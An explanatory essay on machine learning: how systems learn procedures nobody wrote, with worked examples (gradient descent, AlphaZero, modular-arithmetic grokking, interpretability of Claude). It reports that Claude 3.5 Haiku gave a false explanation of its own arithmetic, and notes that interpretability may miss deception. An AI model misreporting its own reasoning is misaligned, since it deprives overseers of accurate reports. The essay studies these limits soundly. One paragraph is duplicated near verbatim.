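# Building machines by learning instead of written procedures, and how they cope with new situations

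## What does it mean to build a machine without writing its procedure?

Machine learning is a way of building computer systems from examples or practice. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the steps that turn an input into an output. In machine learning, engineers supply examples of the task done correctly, or a way of scoring attempts at it, and an automatic process finds the steps. Most systems that now translate text, recognise faces or hold a conversation were built this way, and for many of these tasks nobody has written a program by hand that works nearly as well.

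People disagree about two claims concerning machines built by learning. The first is that engineers can build a machine to do a task without writing its procedure, the sequence of steps that takes it from an input to an output or an action. The second is that such a machine may fail in situations unlike its training. Defenders of these machines usually reply to the second claim that people without relevant experience do badly too.

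### Two ways to read a handwritten 7

Suppose a post office wants a machine that reads the digits in postcodes. A scanner divides the image of each digit into a grid of 28 by 28 squares and records how dark each square is as a number. The machine receives these 784 numbers and must output a digit from 0 to 9.

A programmer who writes the procedure has to define what a handwritten 7 looks like. A reasonable first try is to answer "7" when there is a roughly horizontal stroke near the top and a single stroke running down from its right-hand end. But there are exceptions. Many Europeans put a bar through the stem, and some people add a small tick at the left end of the top stroke, hanging down. A hurried 1 with a long flag passes the test but isn't a 7. If the programmer loosens the test to accept 7s with a curved stem, it also starts to accept 2s with a short foot. The program does stay readable,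 so when it misreads a digit, the programmer can find the line responsible.

Engineers who take the other route fix only a general form of calculation. In a very simple version the machine computes ten scores, one for each digit, and answers with the digit that scores highest. The score for 7 is

score(7) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄

where the x's are the darkness values from the scanner, and b and the w's are numbers that nobody has chosen yet. A square that is usually dark in 7s and light in other digits ought to end up with a large positive w, and a square that is dark mainly in other digits with a negative one. Ten digits with 785 numbers each make 7,850 numbers. These are the machine's parameters, or weights. With one setting of them the arithmetic reads digits tolerably well, and with another setting the very same arithmetic produces rubbish.

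To find good parameters, the engineers collect thousands of digits that people have labelled. A training program tries the current parameters on these examples, measures the error, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. The quantity that training increases or decreases is called the objective. Here it is a measure of error, or loss; for a game-playing machine it might be a reward for winning. After training, even the simple scoring formula above gets roughly nine in ten digits right on standard collections, and networks that stack many such calculations do far better.

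The training distribution is the range of situations the examples came from, together with how often each occurs. If the digits came from forms that American clerks filled in, it contains many plain 7s and few crossed ones. The post office wants generalisation, which means correct performance on digits that were not among the examples. Engineers usually check this by holding back some labelled digits and testing the machine on them. But if those digits came from the same clerks, the test shows very little about how well the machine reads crossed 7s. When French mail starts to arrive, the digits in use differ from the training distribution, a difference that engineers call a distribution shift.

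The large language models behind today's chatbots are of the same general kind, but with billions of parameters or more instead of 7,850. *Wasted large language models* (2026), a study of their environmental costs, describes them as essentially a set of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds. It lists two things that go into producing one: the training data and an algorithm that specifies how to optimise the parameters. Neither the description nor the list includes written instructions for doing the task.

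### Lovelace's remark and Turing's child machine

The idea of building a machine without writing its procedure, and the denial that this is possible, are both older than any machine that could do it. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote a commentary on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". People have usually taken this to mean that it can do only what we know how to order, though her sentence does not contain the word "only". On that reading the learned digit reader should be impossible, because nobody knows how to order a machine, step by step, to recognise a 7 as reliably as a postal clerk does.

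In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Turing (1950) gave several answers to Lovelace's remark. In one, he agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had described the machines she had evidence about, which leaves open whether some other machine could learn. He added that Babbage's Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, a suitable program could make it mimic any other digital machine. If any digital machine can learn, the Analytical Engine could have learned too.

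Turing's more important answer was to propose writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He wanted a machine that could converse well enough to pass for a person, and he guessed that it would need storage for about a billion binary digits. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, some sixty programmers might finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket", so he thought a quicker method desirable. He supposed that a child's brain was something like a new notebook, with rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. Engineers would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and try another.

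To make the machine teachable, he suggested building it so that it became less likely to repeat what it did just before a punishment signal and more likely to repeat what it did just before a reward. He had taught a small machine a few things this way, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also noted that a pupil taught only by rewards and punishments cannot take in more information than the number of them it receives. A child who had to learn a long poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher would therefore need other ways to communicate, such as a language for giving orders.

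If a machine's rules completely describe how it will react, whatever happens to it, it seems paradoxical that learning could change them. Turing replied that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold temporarily, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In the digit reader, the arithmetic of the scores and the routine that adjusts the parameters stay as the programmers wrote them. Learning changes the 7,850 parameters, which hold nearly everything that is specific to digits.

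Turing expected that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought the teacher's ignorance made Lovelace's view, that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, look strange.

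### Red and green together

In the same paper, Turing considered an argument that starts from the untidiness of human life. A rule may tell drivers to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but not what to do if a fault makes both show at once. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause some further difficulty later. Turing fully agreed that it appears impossible to provide rules of conduct that cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

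Turing rejected the conclusion that people therefore cannot be machines. He separated rules of conduct, which are precepts a person can be aware of and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are facts of nature, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A person may have no rule for what to do when traffic lights show red and green together, but will still do something.

Turing's distinction also applies to learned systems. The digit reader has no rule of conduct for a coffee stain, but it has a complete law of behaviour, because its formula gives ten scores for any 784 numbers and it reports the digit with the highest score. A written program that reaches a case its author never considered may also do something silly, or it may stop with an error message. The simple learned program always gives an answer, but the answer may not be any good in a case far from the examples. The traffic-light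 passage is therefore a reason to doubt that writing down enough rules will make a machine safe, but it gives no assurance that a machine that learned instead will do the right thing at the broken light.

### Why writing the rules failed for so many skills

Before electronic machines, a "computer" was a person who did calculations. Turing wrote that to make a machine mimic such a person in some complex operation, one has to ask him how he does it and then translate the answer into a table of instructions. This works if the person can explain his method, as he can for long division, but it runs into trouble if he can't.

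For many other skills, a programmer cannot write the procedure. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and observed that studying the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the economist Autor (2014) named this difficulty and explained how it limits automation. Programmers must fully understand the steps of a task before they can write them down, so they cannot program a task that no one explicitly understands. His examples are breaking an egg over the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird's species from a glimpse, and writing a persuasive paragraph. Bookkeeping and clerical work, by contrast, followed explicit rules, and computers took over much of it.

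This also explains why mathematics was easy for computers while walking and seeing were hard, which puzzled early researchers. According to Autor, people invented logic and arithmetic as formal tools with explicit rules, but sight, balance and common sense evolved, so formalising them requires reverse-engineering what everyone does without thinking.

The expert systems of the 1980s were the largest trial of the ask-and-translate method. An expert system holds a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if–then rules. Its builders, who called themselves knowledge engineers, interviewed doctors, geologists or technicians and turned their answers into code. MYCIN, a forerunner built at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to give advice on bacterial infections. XCON, at the Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out which components belonged in a customer's computer order, and grew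 to thousands of rules. Some of these systems did useful work within narrow limits. Getting the rules out of the experts was slow and expensive, a problem that became known as the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck". An expert would state a general rule, depart from it when shown a real case, and then struggle to explain why. Every added rule could also interact with the old ones. When a case fell outside the rules, the system had no other way to handle it, so hand-written systems, as well as learned ones, can fail in new situations.

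### Samuel's checkers player and "Software 2.0"

By then a working alternative had existed for decades. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer can learn, in eight or ten hours of machine play, to play checkers (draughts) better than the person who wrote its program. This answers Lovelace's objection fairly directly, because Samuel did not know how to play better than he did and so could not have given the machine move-by-move orders for doing it.

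He gave the program the rules of the game, "a sense of direction" and a list of board features that he thought might matter. (He called these features "parameters", but the word is used differently in machine learning now. The parameters of the digit reader correspond to his unknown weights.) The list was incomplete and partly redundant, and he did not say how much each feature should count, or whether it should count for or against a player. The program worked that out through practice.

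Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at the carmaker Tesla, gave the claim its best-known modern form in 2017. He called code that people write "Software 1.0" and neural networks, which hold their instructions as weights, "Software 2.0". The practical reason to use Software 2.0 is mostly convenience. *Agility in Software 2.0* (2021) states that for many applications, it is easier to collect and annotate good data than to explicitly program the mapping from input to output. For example, the post office's clerks can label ten thousand digits in a few days, but none of them can write down how they recognize the digits.

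Karpathy later made the stronger claim, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, that with AI people can "write new programs that we could never hope to write by hand before". They specify an objective, such as accuracy at sorting images, and then search the space of possible programs for a neural network that does well on it. Karpathy added that the task must be verifiable. The AI must be able to "practice" it by making many fresh attempts, and an automatic process must be able to reward each one.

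The method should be strong where this condition holds, as it does in checkers and in the many problems in mathematics and programming where a machine can check the answer. An unforeseen situation is a poor fit, because nobody can set it up ten thousand times in advance and score the results. A learner may still handle such a situation, but only by using what it learned from practising other things.

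### A way round the paradox, and what it may miss

Autor describes two ways to automate a task whose rules nobody knows. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until the task becomes routine. Car factories do this, so robots can fit windscreens there, but repair shops still sent technicians when he was writing because every broken windscreen is a little different. Engineers can also use machine learning, which Autor calls an attempt at an "end-run" around Polanyi's paradox. When people can do a task but cannot explain how, the machine is meant to infer the rules from examples of people doing it.

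His example is the chair. An engineer might define a chair as a thing with legs, arms, a seat and a back, but would soon find chairs that lack a back or legs. A looser definition would include tables. A child makes neither mistake, but cannot state the rule. A learning algorithm doesn't need to be given a theory of what a chair is, because it works out statistically from a large collection of labelled objects which attributes make the label "chair" more or less likely. With luck, it can then recognise chairs whose shapes and materials differ somewhat from those in the collection.

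Autor, however, reports that some computer scientists worry that machine learning will only ever be right on average, while "missing many of the most important and informative exceptions". Others in the field, he reports, expected more computing power and more data to bring the method up to human level or beyond. He gives the sceptics' case some weight, arguing that what makes something a chair is that somebody made it for sitting on, and that purpose may be hard to infer from any number of pictures. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, but a person who thinks about the shape of the cone and the shape of the human body will not try to sit on it.

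This was in 2014, and his examples of the technology have aged. He found translation and voice software only so-so, and he poked fun at a network of 16,000 processors that learned to pick out cats in videos and apparently mistook a pair of coffee cups for one. Systems today are enormously better, and the people who bet on data and computing power have largely been right about average performance. But the worry he reported was about unusual cases. A system can go from 90 per cent right to 99.9 per cent right while its remaining errors stay concentrated in those cases, some of which may matter most. A higher score on ordinary examples therefore makes the exceptions rarer but does not refute the sceptics. Settling the matter requires looking at unusual cases separately.

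### Three things the claim might mean

People who discuss "machines that nobody programmed" often fail to distinguish three claims: that nobody writes the procedure, that nobody knows it, and that nobody specifies anything.

People who say this usually mean just that nobody writes the procedure. Samuel and Karpathy both meant this, and it is true of the digit reader, where no person chose any of the 7,850 numbers. A programmer did write the code that multiplies and adds, which is itself a procedure. But the same code would work equally well for reading letters or sorting X-rays, and it was training that made the machine read digits.

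People understand some learned procedures better than others. Anyone can print out the small digit reader's parameters, and even arrange the weights for 7 in a square and see a faint 7. A printout of billions of parameters is no help. Autor found it ironic that learning programs, built because people can't explain how they do some tasks, cannot "tell" their programmers why they do what they do either. But a program can also be opaque without having learned anything. Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. He had written the program himself and knew exactly how it worked, but people who saw only its replies did not.

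People still have to specify some things when a machine learns its procedure. Samuel supplied the rules of checkers and the features of the board, Karpathy's recipe begins with an objective, and someone had to decide which envelopes the post office would scan. Today's products also contain a good deal of ordinary engineering. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) counts source code, prompts, retrieval systems, tests and policy constraints alongside the weights, and concludes that Software 2.0 widens the job of software engineering without replacing it.

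The objection about new situations depends only on the modest claim that nobody writes the procedure. If nobody writes it, nobody has decided what the machine will do with a crossed 7, or with red and green together, unless someone included such cases in the examples or the tests. The author of a written program has not thought of every case either, as Turing granted. But someone who thinks of a new case later can usually trace the code to find out what the program would do, whereas with a large learned system the practical way to find out is to try it.

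## How does training produce a procedure nobody wrote?

The digit reader's training program repeatedly shifts 7,850 parameters slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. A model with a single parameter is enough to show how a program can find that direction.

### Learning to double

The model is y = w·x, where x is the input, y is the output and w is the parameter. The engineer has three examples, in which inputs of 1, 2 and 3 should give outputs of 2, 4 and 6. Training starts from w = 0, so at first the model outputs 0 for every input.

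The objective is the mean squared error. At w = 0 the three answers are too low by 2, 4 and 6. The squares of these misses are 4, 16 and 36, and their average is 18.67. For any w, the same calculation gives

L(w) = ⅓[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² + (3w − 6)²] = (14/3)(w − 2)²

Plotted against w, this is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 2. The program never draws the bowl. It computes only the slope at the current w, meaning how fast the error rises or falls as w increases. Calculus gives the slope as the average, over the examples, of 2 × (model's answer − correct answer) × x, which here comes to (28/3)(w − 2). At w = 0 the slope is −18.67 (it matches the size of the error by coincidence). The minus sign means that the error falls as w rises, so w should go up. Gradient descent is the rule

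new w = old w − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.05, the first step changes w from 0 to 0 − 0.05 × (−18.67) = 0.933. The program then computes the slope at the new w, takes another step, and repeats the process.

| Step | w | Mean squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.67 | −18.67 |
| 1 | 0.933 | 5.31 | −9.96 |
| 2 | 1.431 | 1.51 | −5.31 |
| 3 | 1.697 | 0.43 | −2.83 |
| 4 | 1.838 | 0.12 | −1.51 |

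Each step covers about 47 per cent of the remaining distance, so w is 1.996 after ten steps and keeps approaching 2. A step size of 0.25 would be too large, because each step would overshoot by more than the error it was correcting, so w would go 0, 4.67, −1.56, 6.74 and keep getting further from 2.

The engineer wrote the form of the model, the error formula and the update rule, but no instruction to double the input. The same code would have produced a machine that triples its input if the examples had been (1, 3), (2, 6) and (3, 9).

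### From one parameter to billions

A model with two parameters, y = v·(u·x), multiplies the input by u and then by v. The setting u = 1, v = 2 doubles the input, and so does u = 4, v = 0.5. The pair that training reaches depends on the starting values. If both parameters start at 0, changing either one alone leaves the output at 0, so both slopes are zero and the training rule never changes either parameter. Engineers therefore start large networks from random numbers.

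Even in this little model, knowing that u is 4 doesn't let you work out what the machine does unless you also know v. The same is true of almost every parameter in a network with billions of them arranged in dozens of layers, which makes large models hard to read. The error also no longer forms a single bowl, and very different settings can do equally well on the examples.

The update rule hardly changes, though. Each parameter gets its own slope and moves a little way against it. Finding the slopes by nudging one parameter at a time would mean running the model billions of times for every step. Programs instead use backpropagation, which works backwards from the error through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus and reusing intermediate results. It finds all the slopes with only a few times the computation needed to run the model once. To reduce the computation further, programs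 usually estimate the slopes from a batch of examples and take a fresh batch for the next step.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Anyone can see what the doubling model learned by looking at w, but with a language model, finding out what it learned is the main difficulty.

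### The next word as the right answer

People had to label the post office's digits, but a language model's main training doesn't need labelling because ordinary text already contains the answers. The program takes a passage, hides what comes next, and has the model assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Suppose the passage is "she put the kettle on for a cup of" and the next word is "tea". If the model gave "tea" a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30, and if it gave 0.6, the loss is 0.51. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives "tea" a slightly higher probability next time.

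Learning to predict text can teach a model more than phrasing. A text may continue "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", or "36+59=" with "95", and a model that has learned some geography or arithmetic will have a lower loss on such passages. Training therefore favours any internal machinery that helps with prediction, without anyone having to list the subjects to be learned.

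Next-word training also favours plausible guessing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. When asked to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, the model produced "Pickleball". The name was unfamiliar, but in most texts some sport follows those words, so next-word training rewards naming one. Further training taught the model to behave differently as a chat assistant, and in the chat format it replied that it could find no record of such a sportsman.

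Lindsey and colleagues found part of the reason. When the model is in the assistant role, its internal signals for "can't answer the question" are active by default, and the signals for a familiar name switch them off. Nobody wrote this rule, though a programmer might well have, and the researchers had to discover it afterwards.

### Forty-four million games of chess

In reinforcement learning, nobody needs to supply right answers. The machine acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. Developers of language models use this method after next-word training, with scores from human raters or automatic checks. An older, purer example is AlphaZero, a program from the London company DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself.

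*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists everything AlphaZero was told about the games. It had the exact rules, which it used to simulate moves and to work out when a game was over and who had won. Its input laid out the position as a grid and marked features such as castling rights and repeated positions. The typical number of legal moves determined how much random exploration it did, and very long games of chess and shogi counted as draws. AlphaZero had none of the additional knowledge built into Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016: values for the pieces, tables of good squares, measures of pawn structure and king safety, a book of openings, and many tricks for deciding which lines to search. It also had no list of board features like the one Samuel's checkers player had needed.

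Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. Before each move in training, AlphaZero simulates 800 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network rates highly or that have gone well in the simulations so far. The share of simulations that each move receives gives another set of probabilities, π, which are usually better than p because some looking ahead has gone into them. The program plays both sides like this until the game ends, and the rules give the result z as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Gradient descent then reduces

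l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for all the parameters. The squared error from the doubling example has returned as (z − v)², applied now to the forecast. The part with the logarithm works like the next-word loss, except that the moves favoured by the search take the place of the word that came next. The last part, with a constant c chosen by the engineers, is a small penalty on large parameters.

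AlphaZero gets only one result per game, the kind of sparse feedback Turing had warned about. It makes up for this partly through the search, which gives the network something to imitate at every move, and partly by playing many games. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 specialised processors.

AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish after about four hours of training. In a 100-game match, the trained version won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers complained that the match conditions didn't suit Stockfish, so the exact margin shouldn't carry much weight. Nobody had given AlphaZero an opening book, yet the twelve openings most popular among human players all turned up frequently in its practice games.

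The training program was general, but the researchers trained a separate network for each game, and each resulting procedure was good for only that game. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

### A network that adds by going round in circles

AlphaZero contains a definite procedure in the trivial sense that it multiplies and adds particular numbers to choose a move. A person could carry out the same arithmetic with pencil and paper and play excellent chess without understanding any of it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a shorter description of what a network computes, one that a person can understand, and run experiments to check that the network really works that way.

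Their clearest success was with a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network that language models use) on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to show that 5 is next to 6. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

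They worked out that the network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes a rotation by wₖ·a, where wₖ = 2πk/113, and the network stores the rotation as a sine and a cosine. Next it combines the rotations for a and b with the identities that schoolchildren learn:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)·sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa)·sin(wₖb)

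For every candidate answer c, it then rotates back by c and scores the candidate with cos(wₖ(a + b − c)). If c is right, the rotations cancel and the cosine equals 1, its maximum. Sums that go past 113 need no extra step, because a full turn ends where it began.

A network that used only one frequency could easily make mistakes, because some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, for instance, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If the five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score only about 1.4.

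The researchers tested whether the network really uses sines and cosines, because analysts can read such patterns into many sets of numbers. A formula with only those five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's final scores. Deleting any one of the five raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest had been doing slight harm. When the researchers blocked the ten internal directions that carry the sines and cosines of the sum, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. The description would probably have failed these tests if the analysts had invented it.

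Nanda and colleagues could also watch the procedure form. The network first memorised its examples, and for thousands of rounds of training it did badly on pairs it had not seen. After around 10,000 rounds, its accuracy on those pairs jumped to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. The trigonometric procedure had been growing inside the network since about round 1,400, alongside the memorised answers, but the jump came only when training removed those answers. A pressure towards small parameters, similar to the penalty in AlphaZero's loss, drove the change, because the trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than memorising. In their experiments, networks trained without this pressure or a substitute for it never made the jump.

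The team didn't write the trigonometric method into the network, and the training objective didn't require it. Another network may not learn exactly the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums, but it argues that these mechanisms share an abstract algorithm.

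Whether a learned procedure looks readable may also depend on how it is analysed. Small networks can learn multiplication modulo a prime as well, and researchers once thought these networks used a messier method, because the patterns were spread over all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the apparent mess came from using an analysis suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed base, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Analysing the network in terms of these exponents showed that it uses a neat method, converting multiplication into addition.

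### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A production language model is far larger, and arithmetic is a tiny part of what it does. Its neurons are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, built from 30 million units called "features". These are mostly inactive and often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, they traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They treated the resulting diagram as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the real model.

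Given "36+59=", the model worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path dealt only with the last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" led to one for "ends in 5", like an entry in a memorised addition table. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

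The researchers asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1", and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. They traced the model again on this longer conversation and found that it had produced 95 by the same two paths, with no carrying. Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition by different processes, and that it explains by imitating explanations people wrote in its training data. The learning programs that Autor wrote about couldn't explain themselves at all. A chatbot will now explain itself fluently to anyone who asks, but this explanation was false, so asking a model how it got an answer is no substitute for looking inside it.

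The last-digit feature also became active in text that wasn't written as a sum. One example was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the year of publication came next. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and the model correctly predicted 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. This is stronger evidence of a general procedure than the sum 36 + 59, which a model could have memorised, because hardly any text explains how to calculate a year from a volume number and a founding date.

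This is stronger evidence of a general procedure than the sum itself. A model could have memorised 36 + 59, but hardly any text explains how to get a year from a volume number and a founding date.

### How much of a large model people can read

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are selective. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they think they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The substitute reproduces the original imperfectly and does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to.

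Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a different instrument, the "Jacobian lens". It takes the activity at some point inside a model and lists the words that such activity tends to make the model produce, now or later, on average over a thousand varied texts. In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a crooked painting. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers, "seven" in later ones, and then the next piece of the word "crookedly".

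The readable part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity. When the researchers suppressed it, the model struggled with more complex reasoning but could still speak fluently, parse what it read and draw many inferences automatically, so much of the procedure must lie elsewhere. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls the lens imperfect. In its basic form it finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and in roughly the first third of the layers its output is mostly noise.

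These figures can't be combined into a percentage of the model that people understand. One counts prompts on which a method gave its users some insight, and the other measures variation in activity, most of which could be either unimportant or essential. Nobody seems to have a good definition of how much of a procedure is known, let alone a number for it.

Other reviews from 2026 reach similar conclusions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a modest language model from 2019, and explaining reasoning or planning in the largest systems. Barez and colleagues write that current approaches leave many behaviours without a full explanation and are hard to scale to frontier models. They also worry that a mechanism found in a substitute network, like the one used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, may not exist in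 the original, because two networks can give the same outputs by different internal methods. Finding no signs of deception in the substitute therefore doesn't show that the original has none.

Better instruments may close some of the gap, as they did for modular multiplication, but some learned procedures may have no short description for any instrument to find. Lindsey and colleagues found the model's mechanisms so complicated, even on simple prompts, that only an enormous diagram could describe them faithfully. Next-word training rewards any method that predicts the text, whether or not it can be described briefly.

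Engineers routinely obtain procedures that nobody wrote, and how this happens is not mysterious. People can also work out what these procedures are, at least in part. They understand the doubling model completely and the modular adder almost completely, but only scattered pieces of a large language model. Those pieces help least in situations unlike the training. Each of Lindsey's diagrams explains the model's behaviour on one particular prompt, which somebody has to think of first, and Barez and colleagues list distribution shift among the conditions under which present methods struggle.

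## What do engineers still have to specify?

Every working system that learns still depends on things people specify, as well as on data and computing power. The claim that nobody programs these machines is therefore false in its strongest sense, that nobody has to specify anything. People make at least six kinds of choice when they build a chatbot, and they made most of them even for the little digit reader.

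| What people choose | What the choice fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The form of the calculation, and so which rules the system can learn and which it learns easily | Ten weighted sums, one per digit |
| Objective | Which of two attempts counts as better | The probability given to the actual next word |
| Data or practice environment | Which situations the system learns from, and how often each occurs | Forms filled in by American clerks; the rules of chess |
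| Tests | What the system must get right before anyone relies on it | Labelled digits held back from training |
| Harness (the ordinary software around a model) | Which tools, memory and instructions the model has | Whether a coding model may delete files |
| Written descriptions of conduct | Which behaviour the trainers try to encourage when no single answer is correct | OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution |

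Engineers also have to specify many smaller settings, some of which, like the step size in the doubling example, determine whether training works at all. The harness can matter a great deal too, and changing it alone can change a model's score on tests such as the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles.

None of these choices lists the steps for doing the task, so nobody writes the procedure. Although engineers might hope to drop some of these choices as learners improve, a learner will always need some assumptions, as a very small example can prove.

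### Sixteen rules for two lamps

Suppose a machine must learn when to go at a traffic light with only a red lamp and a green lamp. Each lamp is on or off, which makes four cases. A rule assigns "stop" or "go" to each case, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The machine has seen what careful drivers do in three of the cases.

| Red lamp | Green lamp | What the drivers did |
|---|---|---|
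| On | Off | Stop |
| Off | On | Go |
| Off | Off | Stop |
| On | On | No example |

Each example eliminates half of the remaining rules, so the number falls from sixteen to eight, then four, then two. The last two are "go whenever green is on" and "go when green is on and red is off". They give the same result for every example the machine has seen, but differ for Turing's broken light, which shows both colours at once. Something other than the examples must therefore determine what the machine does at the broken light.

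A cleverer learner wouldn't do better on average. The three examples could have turned out in eight ways, and each way leaves two possible rules, one with "stop" in the fourth case and one with "go". Either answer is right under one of these rules and wrong under the other, so the learner gets the fourth case right for eight of the 16 rules, or 50 per cent. Tossing a coin does as well on average, and so does a learner designed to pick whichever answer looks less likely.

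David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996, one of several results that people call "no free lunch" theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it roughly like this: every learner gets 50 per cent of unseen examples right, averaged over all yes/no classification problems. A learner that beats chance on the problems people care about must therefore favour some rules over others that fit the same data equally well. This preference is its inductive bias. Engineers don't have to write it down, and often don't know exactly what it is, but they introduce it when they choose an architecture and a training method.

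### Why learning works anyway

Wolpert's theorem gives every possible rule the same weight. Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems don't come from anything like an even draw, in which every possibility is equally likely. They measure the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program. Most strings of a million binary digits have no program much shorter than the string itself, and at most about one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. An even draw therefore almost always produces noise, from which no learner could learn anything. Real datasets compress well, which means they contain patterns.

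Neural networks seem to favour such patterns. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, turned each row into a picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. These networks were designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but in these pictures it meant nothing for two pixels to be neighbours. The networks still did well, and a calculation based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their performance.

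The researchers also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random parameters, produced simple repeating sequences far more often than choosing sequences uniformly at random would. At least part of the preference for simple sequences therefore comes from the architecture.

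A preference can also come from the training method. In the modular adder, the pressure towards small parameters favoured trigonometry over memorising.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in arguments about how far people can automate machine learning. They are right that the theorems don't show that every kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. But the difficulty at the traffic light is that two rules fit the examples, so something other than the examples has to pick one, whether or not we average over all 16 rules.

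A learner that favours simple rules would wrongly drive on at the broken light, because "Go whenever green is on" mentions one lamp and the other rule mentions two. The same preference might work very well almost everywhere else. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between handling a whole problem poorly and failing on unusual test cases, and their defence concerns whole problems.

An engineer could repair the machine by adding an example of the broken light to its training data, or by changing the objective to penalise a collision much more than a needless stop. The second repair would favour stopping when the right action is uncertain. Both require somebody to know something about traffic.

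### The Bitter Lesson and its limits

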